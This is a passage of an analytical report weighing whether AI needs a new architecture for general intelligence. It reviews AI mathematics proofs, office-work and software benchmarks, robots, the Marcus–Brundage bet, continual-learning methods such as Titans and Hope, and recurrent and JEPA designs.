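ARC Prize describes recent AI proofs as exhaustive work on problems that people had already formalized. That description fits the elliptic curves well, and critics can extend it to the other results. A company can run thousands of agents at once and use a proof checker to reject every failure without human effort, and the public hears only about the successes.

The 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes work ran for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. If each had tried one idea a minute, they would have tried about 53 million. That is enough to go through every combination of 25 yes-or-no choices, but a proof of this kind contains far more choices, so the agents must have been good at picking promising steps.

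Checking parts of a proof separately makes search much more powerful. If a proof consists of 40 lemmas with 25 choices each, and a program can check each lemma by itself, the agents need only 40 times the work of proving a single lemma. But they have to choose the right lemmas, and much of what mathematicians call understanding lies in that choice. People also search, by trying ideas and discarding most of them.

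When companies don't report failed attempts, we can't tell how often their models succeed, but we can still tell that they sometimes do. In the summer, OpenAI published solutions by an early version of Astra to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried. If it tried 1,000 in total, the success rate was 1%, which would make the model unreliable. Even so, a system that only retrieved answers would have solved none. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that two companies released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, with different lower bounds on circuit size, which also makes a lucky accident less likely.

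A stronger argument against the claim that the models understand is that nobody can learn much from some of these proofs. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the Riemann proof ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A mathematician who understands a proof can normally state its main idea.

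This varies between results, though. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, and human experts did manage to understand that proof. The Jacobian counterexample turned out to have a short explanation. When Moshkovitz asked Astra what a central component of the Unique Games proof achieved, it answered by combining claims from throughout the paper. None of this proves that the models understand mathematics as people do, but a critic who calls the work mere search needs to explain how the search succeeded among so many possibilities.

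In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about people who dismiss each new AI achievement and then name another that would really impress them. The complaint is fair against critics who had treated famous open problems as a test. Those critics can still point out that people posed all these problems, and that models have less of a record of choosing which questions to ask or building new theories.

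These results contradict the simple form of the competence claim, but they are consistent with a weaker form, in which models combine methods that are well represented in their training. Mathematics suits such models unusually well because textbooks and papers contain a vast number of methods, and automatic checking allows almost unlimited practice.

### What the companies disclose about the models

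The Jacobian map came from a general-purpose model that outside teams also used to play the ARC games. OpenAI described the model behind the ten proofs as an internal version of its next major product. So at least some of these results came from general language models, not programs built only to prove theorems. The models wrote out their reasoning, and in many cases software checked their proofs.

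Neither company publishes the detailed design of its leading models, so outsiders don't know how many layers the models have, how closely their attention resembles the original transformer's, or whether they contain some new form of memory. Outsiders therefore can't say that an unmodified transformer proved the Unique Games Conjecture.

This uncertainty supports the architecture claim less than it might seem to. If the models are ordinary transformers with better training and more computation, that design was good enough for mathematics at the highest level. If they contain an undisclosed architectural leap, critics were right that one was needed, but it has already been made. In either case, whatever still separates these models from human-level general intelligence must lie outside this kind of mathematics.

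### Software, office work and a shop

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean. A client may not know exactly what they want, and a mistake in a contract or a marketing plan can go unnoticed for months.

Software lies in between, since programs can test code but can't check whether it does what the customer needs. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length was about an hour for the best models in early 2025. A year later it was over ten hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide margin of error, and by December 2026 models often finished tasks that would take a person a day or more.

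Very long tasks may be less of an obstacle than LeCun's formula for compounding errors implies. *i underestimated ai capabilities again* points out that a one-day programming task is hard to divide because it involves many small, connected decisions. A month-long project, by contrast, can benefit from a written design and separate pieces that several people build in parallel. Agents can work the same way, checking each piece before moving on.

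In one study, coding agents increased the amount of code but not the amount of software that teams shipped. People still had to review the code, and they could not keep up. Ars Technica reported on the study in October, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays that report.

Tests of office work give very different results depending on how much of a job they include. OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, uses tasks that professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models first tested, did at least as well as the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

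The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety published a month after GDPval, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects, including architectural drawings, animations and small video games. The best agent at the time produced work a client would accept on only 2.5% of them. The projects took people about 29 hours on average, compared with about seven for a GDPval task, and often required several kinds of files that had to fit together. Much better models have appeared since, so the 2.5% is out of date. But the gap between results on the two tests that autumn is still a good reason not to assume that models which succeed on well-defined tasks can do whole jobs.

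Running a business also involves dealing with customers who push back. In 2025 Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office, where it chose products, set prices and dealt with customers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money over about a month. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let employees talk it into discounts. Later that year, newer models mostly made a profit, though people could still persuade them to accept bad deals. These models had better tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs before quoting a price. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to these tools and procedures, which are part of the harness.

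### Robots and driverless cars

Household robots are much further behind. When the company 1X began taking orders for its humanoid robot NEO in October 2025, it planned to have people remotely guide the robot through chores it had not learned. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no humanoid robot in use was "even on the same continent as 1% as productive as a human".

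Robots' failures with poor hardware and little data don't show what the same networks could do with better hardware and more data. A critic could see these failures as support for the architecture claim, since a ten-year-old can clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. But robots also need durable hands, good touch sensors and safe motors, and there is no dataset comparable to the Internet for the forces involved in handling a wet glass.

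Driverless cars avoid some of these problems, because the hardware is mature and companies can record enormous amounts of driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has carried passengers without a driver in Phoenix since 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. Its cars encounter rare events that no training set covers completely, which was zelphirkalt's main worry. They also depend on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and staff who can give guidance when the software can't resolve a situation. Waymo took more than a decade to reach this point, while a teenager learns to drive in weeks, so the cars are better evidence that a machine can become competent in one field than that it can learn quickly.

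### The Marcus and Brundage bet

Gary Marcus, who has criticized neural networks since the 1990s, has a bet on a broader set of abilities with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the ten tasks they agreed on in December 2024. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000. They left out robotics so that the result would not depend on advances in hardware.

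A panel of judges will decide the bet. Developers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, for example $1 million of computation and ten weeks of one person's work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Early forecasters favoured Marcus, with 83% on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

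At the end of 2025, *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the ten. In September 2026, Marcus put the number solved at "approximately zero". The judges have not ruled on any of them, but the evidence now differs a great deal between tasks:

| Task | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Undecided |
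| Answer questions about a new novel | Perhaps met in 2025 |
| Write newspaper-quality obituaries without inventions | Undecided; models still invent facts |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Strong results on the ARC games, mixed results elsewhere |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Undecided; a single invented case is a failure |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Long projects are common, but "bug-free" is a strict standard |
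| Write Pulitzer-quality books | No strong candidate |
| Write Oscar-quality screenplays | No strong candidate |
| Make Nobel-quality discoveries almost unaided | Strong candidates in mathematics |
| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Strong evidence from the Lean proofs |

Marcus's estimate came before OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result and now looks too low for the last two tasks. Judges could still disagree about whether mathematics counts as science, and the Riemann proof had too much human guidance to qualify. The agreed clarification of the final task requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas, so formalizing its own proofs is not enough for a model to pass.

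The video game task is harder to judge. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May, but took about 112,000 steps. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, in which models struggled to improve with repeated attempts. The bet requires mastering the basics of "almost any" new game, so a few such failures could lose Brundage the task. If the judges also reject the books and the screenplays, Brundage will need all eight of the other tasks.

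## Trials of models that learn after training or from little data

Most tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet test what a system can do when it first encounters them. A person in a new job also improves over the following months, often after seeing something only once or twice. Language models do not improve like this while people use them, and they need enormous amounts of text to become competent. Critics often cite these two gaps as reasons AI needs a new architecture. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) call both gaps architectural and think scaling alone is unlikely to close them.

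### What a model keeps after a conversation

The first gap is that using a model leaves its weights unchanged. A model that makes a mistake on Monday is just as likely to repeat it on Tuesday, unless its context window contains a record of the mistake or its developer has trained a new version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the usual cycle, in which a company collects feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it. S&P Global (2026) notes that many people wrongly believe models learn while people are talking to them.

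In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but cannot form lasting new ones. A model has only what it learned in training and what is in its context window.

Companies also have a reason to keep the weights fixed. A safety test of a fixed model stays valid until the next update, but a model that learned from its users could change the day after the test.

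### The words a child hears

The second gap is that models need far more examples than people to reach a similar level. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, asks researchers to train language models on about as many words as a child encounters. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives the number of words children encounter each year, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) gives the total by age 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives the figure for current models.

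| Learner | Words |
|---|---|
| Child, per year | 2 to 7 million |
| Child, by age 13 | Under 100 million |
| BabyLM model, smaller track | Under 10 million |
| BabyLM model, larger track | Under 100 million |
| Current language model | Trillions |

A child who hears 7 million words a year would need more than 140,000 years to hear a trillion. By a deliberately generous estimate in the blog post *AI Learning Efficiency*, a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day would have heard only 105 million by the age of four. The post argues that a system this bad at learning is not generally intelligent, and that any system able to learn language from so few words would have to depart from the current approach.

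The totals exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model also learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages from its trillions of words. A fairer comparison would count the words a model needs to reach a child's level in one language, which is roughly what BabyLM tests.

A common reply is that evolution has already done much of a child's learning, while a model starts with random weights. *AI Learning Efficiency* answers that the human genome holds only about 700 megabytes, much less than the weights of even a small language model, and that genes do not vary with the language a child will speak. This is a good argument that children do not inherit a trained language model, but evolution could still have supplied a good learning procedure, which takes much less space than the knowledge it produces. If so, the reply partly supports the critics, since engineers might also find a better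 procedure, in either the architecture or the training method.

The senses also supply information that a word count leaves out. Zador and colleagues point out that a child has spent months picking up objects before learning the word "heavy". The organizers of the second BabyLM Challenge think that vision may play a large role in learning language. But children born blind also learn to speak, so vision cannot explain the whole difference.

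### Catastrophic forgetting

The transformer architecture allows developers to keep training a model after release, but new training tends to damage old abilities, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two weights, a and b, is enough to show how this happens. It takes two inputs, x and y, and computes a × x + b × y. In task A, both inputs are 1 and the answer should be 2. In task B, x is 1, y is 0 and the answer should be 3. At each step the training software works out the error, which is the correct answer minus the network's answer, and changes the weights as follows:

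a ← a + 0.5 × error × x

b ← b + 0.5 × error × y

| Stage | a | b | Answer to A (correct: 2) | Answer to B (correct: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step on A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Then one step on B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Then a second step on B | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Then many more steps on B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Many steps that alternate between A and B | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

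The network learns A in one step. Training on B then raises a, which changes the answer to A from 2 to 4 because that answer also depends on a. The software doesn't detect the change because it no longer tests the network on A. The last row shows that the network could fit both tasks, and that it forgot A only because it was trained on them one after the other.

One remedy for forgetting is to alternate between old and new examples, as AI companies do. Another, elastic weight consolidation, limits changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Making models larger may also help, because ordinary text interfered much less with rare tasks in the larger models that Huang and colleagues trained.

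A more popular remedy is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights W alone and trains a small addition:

W′ = W + B × A

Here A and B are narrow tables of numbers. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With eight rows in A and eight columns in B, the addition needs only 65,536. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, reports that Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models in this way. It says the method works for small updates but not for larger expansions of a model's skills. The customer trains the addition separately, so the model still does not learn from each conversation.

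### Notes and search

The smallest departure from the standard transformer is to leave all its weights alone and have the harness carry notes from one session to the next:

new notes = model(old notes, latest session)

GPT-6 Astra scored more than 30 points higher on the ARC games when it kept its earlier reasoning, with no change to its weights. But a game is short compared with a job, and the model loses anything it leaves out of its notes.

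A developer can instead keep everything in a very long context window, although each new token takes more computation as the text grows. BABILong tests whether models can use facts scattered through very long texts. Behrouz and colleagues report that the large models in their comparison, including GPT-4, failed once the text reached about 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. Developers have since replaced those models.

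With retrieval, the harness loads only some of the past records into the window. It splits the records into passages and turns each passage, along with the current question, into a vector. It then loads the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. On BABILong, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights that used retrieval also lost accuracy as the text grew, but its accuracy held fairly steady beyond 256,000 tokens.

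Retrieval works best when the question resembles the record. A search for an address will probably find it, but a search may miss a lesson such as "this client says yes when they mean maybe", which could matter in many situations that share no words with it.

Companies also process past sessions between conversations. Agentic Up's *Continual learning in mid-2026* (2026) describes an update to ChatGPT called Dreaming, in which the model writes synthetic examples of what it learned in a session. The developer can use these examples to "fine-tune or condition" the model. Only fine-tuning would change the weights, so the description leaves open whether ChatGPT learns in this sense or is only given better information in its input.

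### Updating weights while reading

Test-time training goes further and changes some of the weights during use. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, built the most thorough trial of this on long texts. Their model predicts each next token as it reads, as in pretraining. After every batch of about 1,000 tokens, it makes one adjustment:

W_new = W_old − η × (average gradient of the prediction error over the batch)

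The gradient is the direction in which changing the weights would increase the error fastest, so each update moves the weights the opposite way, and η sets the size of the step. Attention covers only about the last 8,000 tokens, so older tokens can affect the model only through changes to its weights.

To limit forgetting, Tandon and colleagues restrict updates to the last quarter of the network's blocks and give each of those blocks a fixed layer that stores knowledge from pretraining.

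An ordinary model gains little from such updates because its training never prepared it for them. In a small experiment with a network that had no attention, the updates barely helped until the researchers changed the training too. For each training text, the software ran the updates, measured the prediction error along the way, and adjusted the starting weights to reduce that error. After this training, the small network did almost as well as one with full attention.

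The main comparison used models with 3 billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. The model with updates predicted texts of up to 128,000 tokens at least as well as a transformer with full attention, and processed the longest ones 2.7 times as fast. Two designs with a running memory, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind as the texts got longer.

Exact recall was much worse. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time and the updated model 6% of the time. The updated model's 8,000-token window covers about 6% of such a text, and its success rates at shorter lengths also match the window's share of the text. The model seems to have found the passkey only when it was still in the window. The updates preserved the gist of the earlier text but not this kind of detail, so a practical system would probably also need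 notes or retrieval.

One control experiment separated the effect of the architecture from that of the updates. With 760 million weights, the ordinary transformer had a prediction error of 2.827. The slightly modified network had an error of 2.825 without updates and 2.805 with them. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from the learning procedure, and Tandon and colleagues conclude that architecture played a minor role. By this report's definitions, their work mainly changes the training method, although the weights now keep changing during use.

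Training is still slow, taking 3.4 times as long as for a standard transformer at the short text lengths that account for most pretraining. The model started each new text with its original weights, so the trial measured learning within one text, not over months of use. Tandon and colleagues cite an earlier robot experiment in which carrying weight changes forward improved results much more than resetting them.

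### Titans and its memory of surprises

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, added a separate memory to the transformer. The memory M is itself a small neural network. For every token, the model computes a key k and a value v, as in attention, and the memory learns to return the value when given the key. Its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

and it changes after each token according to two rules:

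S_new = η × S_old − θ × (gradient of ℓ)

M_new = (1 − α) × M_old + S_new

The gradient measures surprise, so a token that the memory already predicts well has a small gradient and changes the memory little. S carries some of the recent surprise forward, so the memory also records what comes just after a surprising token. α sets how much of the old memory the model erases, from none at 0 to all at 1. The model computes new values of α, η and θ from each token.

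Suppose, for example, that the memory is a single number, the key is 1, the value is 10, θ is 0.25, and α and η are 0. The memory goes from 0 to 5 the first time the token appears, then to 7.5 and 8.75 when it repeats. Each repetition changes the memory less because it is less surprising.

The researchers trained models with 170 million to 760 million weights on 15 or 30 billion tokens. Titans did better than transformers with the same context window and about as well as transformers that could attend to the whole text. It could also handle texts of more than 2 million tokens.

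Google did not release the code for Titans, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri wrote their own version for *Titans Revisited* (2025). The memory consistently helped, but the complete system did not always beat established models. In a movie recommendation test, adding the memory raised the ranking score from 0.34 to 0.44, compared with 0.45 for the established model.

Di Nepi and colleagues then froze the rest of the network and let only the memory learn from new text. After 50 passes through the data, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with further training it slowly fell. They suggest that the frozen network kept producing keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their models were very weak, predicting only about 5% of hidden words correctly, so the result is weak evidence about large models. Still, it suggests that attaching a memory to a finished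 network may not be enough for it to keep learning.

Titans' memory also does not last. *ATLAS* (2025), a later paper from the same line of work, says that typically no learning or skill carries over to a new context once the memory is cleared, so it uses the term "test time memorization" rather than "test time training".

### Hope and memories that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning* tries to make some of the memory more durable. Its model, Hope, contains a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with an interval of C tokens stays fixed until C tokens have passed, then changes by

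W_new = W_old − (sum of η × gradient over the last C tokens)

If three blocks have intervals of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, then while the model reads 8,192 tokens, the first changes 16 times, the second four times and the third once. If the fastest block overwrites something useful, a slower one may still hold it. Hope also contains a version of Titans' memory in which the rules for computing keys and values change with experience. This could help with the mismatch that Di Nepi and colleagues suspected.

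An ordinary transformer is a special case of this design, with one block that never updates, so the researchers could start with existing Llama 3 models. They divided the models' layers into faster and slower blocks and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. For comparison, they gave unmodified Llama 3 models the same extra training. The modified models were better at sorting texts into categories that arrived in stages, such as 150 kinds of customer request. They also did better than models trained with elastic weight consolidation.

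The most informative test used Kalamang and Manchu, two languages largely new to the models. When the models learned one language and then translated from it into English, the modified versions did at least as well as the ordinary one. When they learned both in sequence, the ordinary model lost almost all of its gains. Each additional level of memory reduced the loss, and with three levels the model translated almost as well as the ordinary model had after learning only one language.

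Behrouz and colleagues also trained models from scratch, with up to 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. At the largest size, the average score on eight tests, mostly of common sense, was 53.4% for the transformer, 56.8% for Titans and 58.0% for Hope. The transformer did best at extracting exact facts from a document. On one such test it scored 67.3%, compared with 41.9% for Hope.

These results give the architecture claim some of its best support so far, because the ordinary Llama models received the same extra training and still forgot the first language. However, the change was fairly modest, and it is closer to the add-on memory that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested than to a replacement for the transformer. The same group designed both Hope and the two-language test. Hope also uses more computer memory, and the test did not let the ordinary models take notes or search. A follow-up,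 *VisionHOPE* (2026), adapts the self-modifying part to images and limits the size of each update for stability. The models in the published trials are still far smaller than those that companies sell.

### Small models trained from scratch on ARC

The ARC puzzles test data efficiency differently, because a developer can train a small model on about a thousand of them and nothing else. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by a developer who posts as evilmathkid, describes an eight-layer transformer trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

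| System | Design | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 weights, no pretraining | 20% | – |
| evilmathkid's model | Transformer | 44% | 7% |
| *arc tiny transformer models* | Transformer with 50 million weights, adapted during the test | 47.75% | – |
| *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* | Repeated use of the same layers | 50.0% | 8.3% |
| BDH-CQ | Recurrent network with 150 million weights | 29.5% | – |

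The first figure comes from ARC Prize, and the others come from the projects themselves, including *arc tiny transformer models*, *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) and *BDH-CQ* (2026). The systems used different amounts of data and computation, so the table can't be used to rank the designs. BDH-CQ, for instance, learned from a larger collection of puzzles and was designed for a very low cost per puzzle.

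evilmathkid's model learned from the worked examples in the test puzzles, but never from the hidden answers. Critics called this training on the test, while evilmathkid compares it to carrying a textbook into an exam and learning from it there. A fairer objection is that the model trained on all the test puzzles together, whereas a person sees them one at a time. When the model was trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell to 20%.

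Learning during the test can raise a model's score considerably. The transformer with 50 million weights scored 9% with fixed weights and a single answer per puzzle. With test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered versions of each puzzle, it scored 47.75%, though part of the gain may come from the extra candidates. In the usual procedure, which *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes, the model returns to its original weights after each puzzle, so it can solve 400 puzzles without getting better at them.

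evilmathkid had expected that a score of 45% would need ideas beyond the transformer, and now thinks that 65% is possible without them. Smaller design choices mattered a lot. When the model received only each cell's place in a sequence, instead of coordinates in three dimensions, its score fell from 44% to 24%. Removing the label that identified each puzzle had the same effect.

These models are good evidence that a transformer does not need the whole Internet to learn abstract rules, but they can only solve ARC puzzles. Their developers also built in some knowledge, such as the fact that rotating a puzzle or changing its colours usually leaves its rule unchanged. evilmathkid dislikes this shortcut and would like to remove it. People still do better than these models without first practising on a thousand puzzles, although they bring years of experience with shapes and objects.

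### Whether notes count as learning

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, argued in 2025 that notes and context do not amount to learning. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives the next one written instructions about what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, he argued, however good the instructions became. According to the LessWrong post *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, the lack of continual learning is Patel's first reason for expecting AGI later than many people at the leading companies do.

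*Prosaic Continual Learning* replies that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The saxophone example is a weaker objection to this view than it looks, because a language model is rarely a beginner. A professional saxophonist can play an unfamiliar piece from written music, and a model that already writes well may likewise need only a page of notes to adopt a company's style. Patel's argument is stronger for skills the model lacks and nobody can put into words.

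The post about an overhang accepts that models need to learn by updating their weights, but argues that recent methods may make this possible sooner than people assume if those methods scale. In that case, the gap Patel describes would be real but would close sooner than he expects.

An experiment could separate these views. Several copies of one model would do the same unfamiliar job for a few months, with far more material than fits in the context window. The job should contain patterns that nobody has written down, such as what a particular client tends to reject. Each copy would have the same computing budget but a different way of carrying experience forward:

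| Copy | What carries over from day to day |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing |
| Notes | Written notes and searchable records |
| Further training | Notes, records and weight updates in an ordinary transformer |
| Built-in memory | Notes, records and a learned memory such as Hope's |

The researchers would give all the copies new problems every week and check whether they had kept their old abilities. If Patel is right, the copy with notes will soon stop improving while those that change their weights continue to improve. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that the copy with notes will keep up with the others on most of the work. People doing the same job would show how much improvement to expect.

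If the ordinary transformer keeps improving with further training and retains its old skills, then lasting memory does not require an architectural leap. The claim that it does would gain strong support if the model with built-in memory did much better than the ordinary transformer trained by any method, and if the advantage held in larger models.

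## Trials of recurrent, world-model and symbolic designs

Critics want more from a new architecture than lasting memory. Researchers have also built models that think for longer without writing text, learn from video and robots instead of text, or reason with explicit rules. Several have impressive scores for their size or cost, but it is harder to tell how well an ordinary transformer would have done with the same data and training.

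### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer gets extra steps without writing them down, because it runs the same layers several times before it predicts a token:

h_new = f(h_old, x)

Here x is the input, h holds the vectors the model is processing, and f is the repeated block of layers. Each repetition adds computation steps but no weights. The idea goes back to the 2018 Universal Transformer.

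On the puzzle of five objects, a model that writes the order after each swap needs a million lines for a million swaps. A looped model could repeatedly combine the swaps in pairs and finish in about 20 rounds, running more rounds for a longer series. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* also finds that loops are more efficient for work that can be done in parallel. Written reasoning is still better for some problems that are too hard to solve exactly, because a model that picks its words partly at random can estimate the answer from many samples.

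In one of the largest published trials, a team led by ByteDance trained looped models called Ouro, with up to 2.6 billion weights, on 7.7 trillion tokens in 2025. By running their input through the same layers four times, the models matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion weights on many tests. Four passes through 2.6 billion weights take about as much computation as one pass through 10.4 billion, so looping mainly saved memory. The comparison was not controlled, because the ordinary models came from other companies and had different training data. In smaller controlled experiments, looping helped models combine the facts they had, but not store more.

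Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, replaces words in a chain of thought with vectors. The model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token and reading it back. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a written sentence usually commits the model to one. The model first learns from written solutions, and training then gradually replaces written steps with vectors.

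The researchers compared Coconut with three other ways of training GPT-2, a small model from 2019. One of these gradually removed the written steps without replacing them.

| Training | School mathematics | Logic puzzles that need search |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Written steps gradually removed | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |

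Coconut beat written reasoning on the logic puzzles, but so did a version that fed no vectors back, so the gradual training seems to explain most of that gain. The vectors helped a little on mathematics, but written reasoning was still clearly better there.

### What produced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score

In June 2025 Sapient, a company in Singapore, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, or HRM. Sapient reported that the model, which has only 27 million weights, scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles. It attributed the result to a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow module plans while a fast module works out details. The two modules take turns updating a shared internal state, and then the model produces a draft of the answer grid. An outer loop feeds the draft back for another round until the model outputs a stop signal.

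ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which is still high for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation then changed one part of the system at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of HRM, and level with it when there is no refinement |
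| Refine the draft once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight rounds instead of one | Score doubles |
| Train only on the puzzles in the test, without the 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Use 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Close to the best score |

The hierarchy that HRM is named for therefore contributed little. Even the five-point gap may overstate its contribution, because HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer's settings.

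The outer loop mattered much more, mostly during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher on its first draft, before any refinement, than a model trained with one. Repetition had therefore improved the weights as well as adding computation for each answer. An ordinary transformer can use the same loop, so this is a small architectural change combined with a new training method.

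HRM is also severely limited because it can only be used on puzzles whose labels were in its training data. It receives a new grid with the puzzle's label but without the worked examples, so it has to learn what the label means from those examples during training. ARC Prize suspects that HRM's method will not generalize.

The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, drops HRM's two modules. A single network keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes, both stored as vectors. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the draft, and repeats the process. With about 7 million weights, it scored roughly 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. It did better than HRM with a simpler network, which is further evidence against the need for a hierarchy. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*,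 point out that the original results left open how much came from the architecture, from computation during the test or from built-in knowledge of the puzzles. evilmathkid's transformer, which has no such loop, later reached 44% and 7%, so scores at this level don't require recursion, though recursion may make them possible with fewer weights.

### Prediction without pixels

LeCun bases his proposed leap on a different complaint, that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), he left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. He now runs AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), whose founders say they share the belief that "real intelligence does not start in language".

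A network could learn about the world by predicting the next frame of a video, pixel by pixel, but much of what a camera records is unpredictable. If a leaf is equally likely to move left or right, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is a blur between the two, which matches neither outcome. AMI's mission statement, which Conffab reposted, says that generating the data works very well for language but poorly for much of the data from cameras and other sensors.

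LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes it as a world model without generation. An encoder turns each image into a vector z, and a predictor uses the current vector and the robot's action a to predict the next vector. The training software reduces the error

‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

where F is the predictor. Training also changes the encoder, which can therefore leave the leaf out of z and keep the position of the tree.

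This freedom means the encoder can give every image the same vector. The predictor is then always right and the error is zero, but the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, avoids it by taking the target vectors from a slowly changing copy of the encoder. A newer method adds a penalty called SIGReg, which pushes the vectors for different images towards a bell-shaped spread in every direction. A collapsed encoder has no spread, so it incurs a high penalty. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) presents this method as an attempt to replace engineering tricks with a single principle.

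The robot receives a picture of the goal. To choose the robot's actions, the planner tries many sequences in the model and picks the one whose predicted final vector is closest to the goal's vector.

### JEPA on robots

V-JEPA 2 learned from more than a million hours of Internet video, and then from less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Meta tested it on arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. It picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. For these longer tasks, people supplied pictures of intermediate goals. It succeeded less often when it only had to grasp the object, in 65% of attempts with the cup and 25% with the box. Octo, an earlier robot model that learns to imitate recorded actions, picked up and placed the cup in 15% of attempts and the box in 10%.

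Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained the largest JEPA predictor so far, with 8 billion weights, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. It needs only a picture of the final goal. They compared it with π0.5, a model that takes instructions in words:

| Task on a real robot arm | π0.5 | RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
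| Grasp an object | 5% | 60% | 67% |
| Lift an object | 0% | 30% | 50% |
| Pick up and place | 53% | 21% | 27% |

Zholus and colleagues warn against comparing the models directly, because they had different training and received different kinds of instruction. They suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because verbs like "lift" are rare in its robot data, which consists mostly of picking and placing. If so, π0.5 depends on common patterns in the way the competence claim describes. RoboJEPA avoids this problem because its goals are pictures, but it did worse on the task π0.5 had trained on most.

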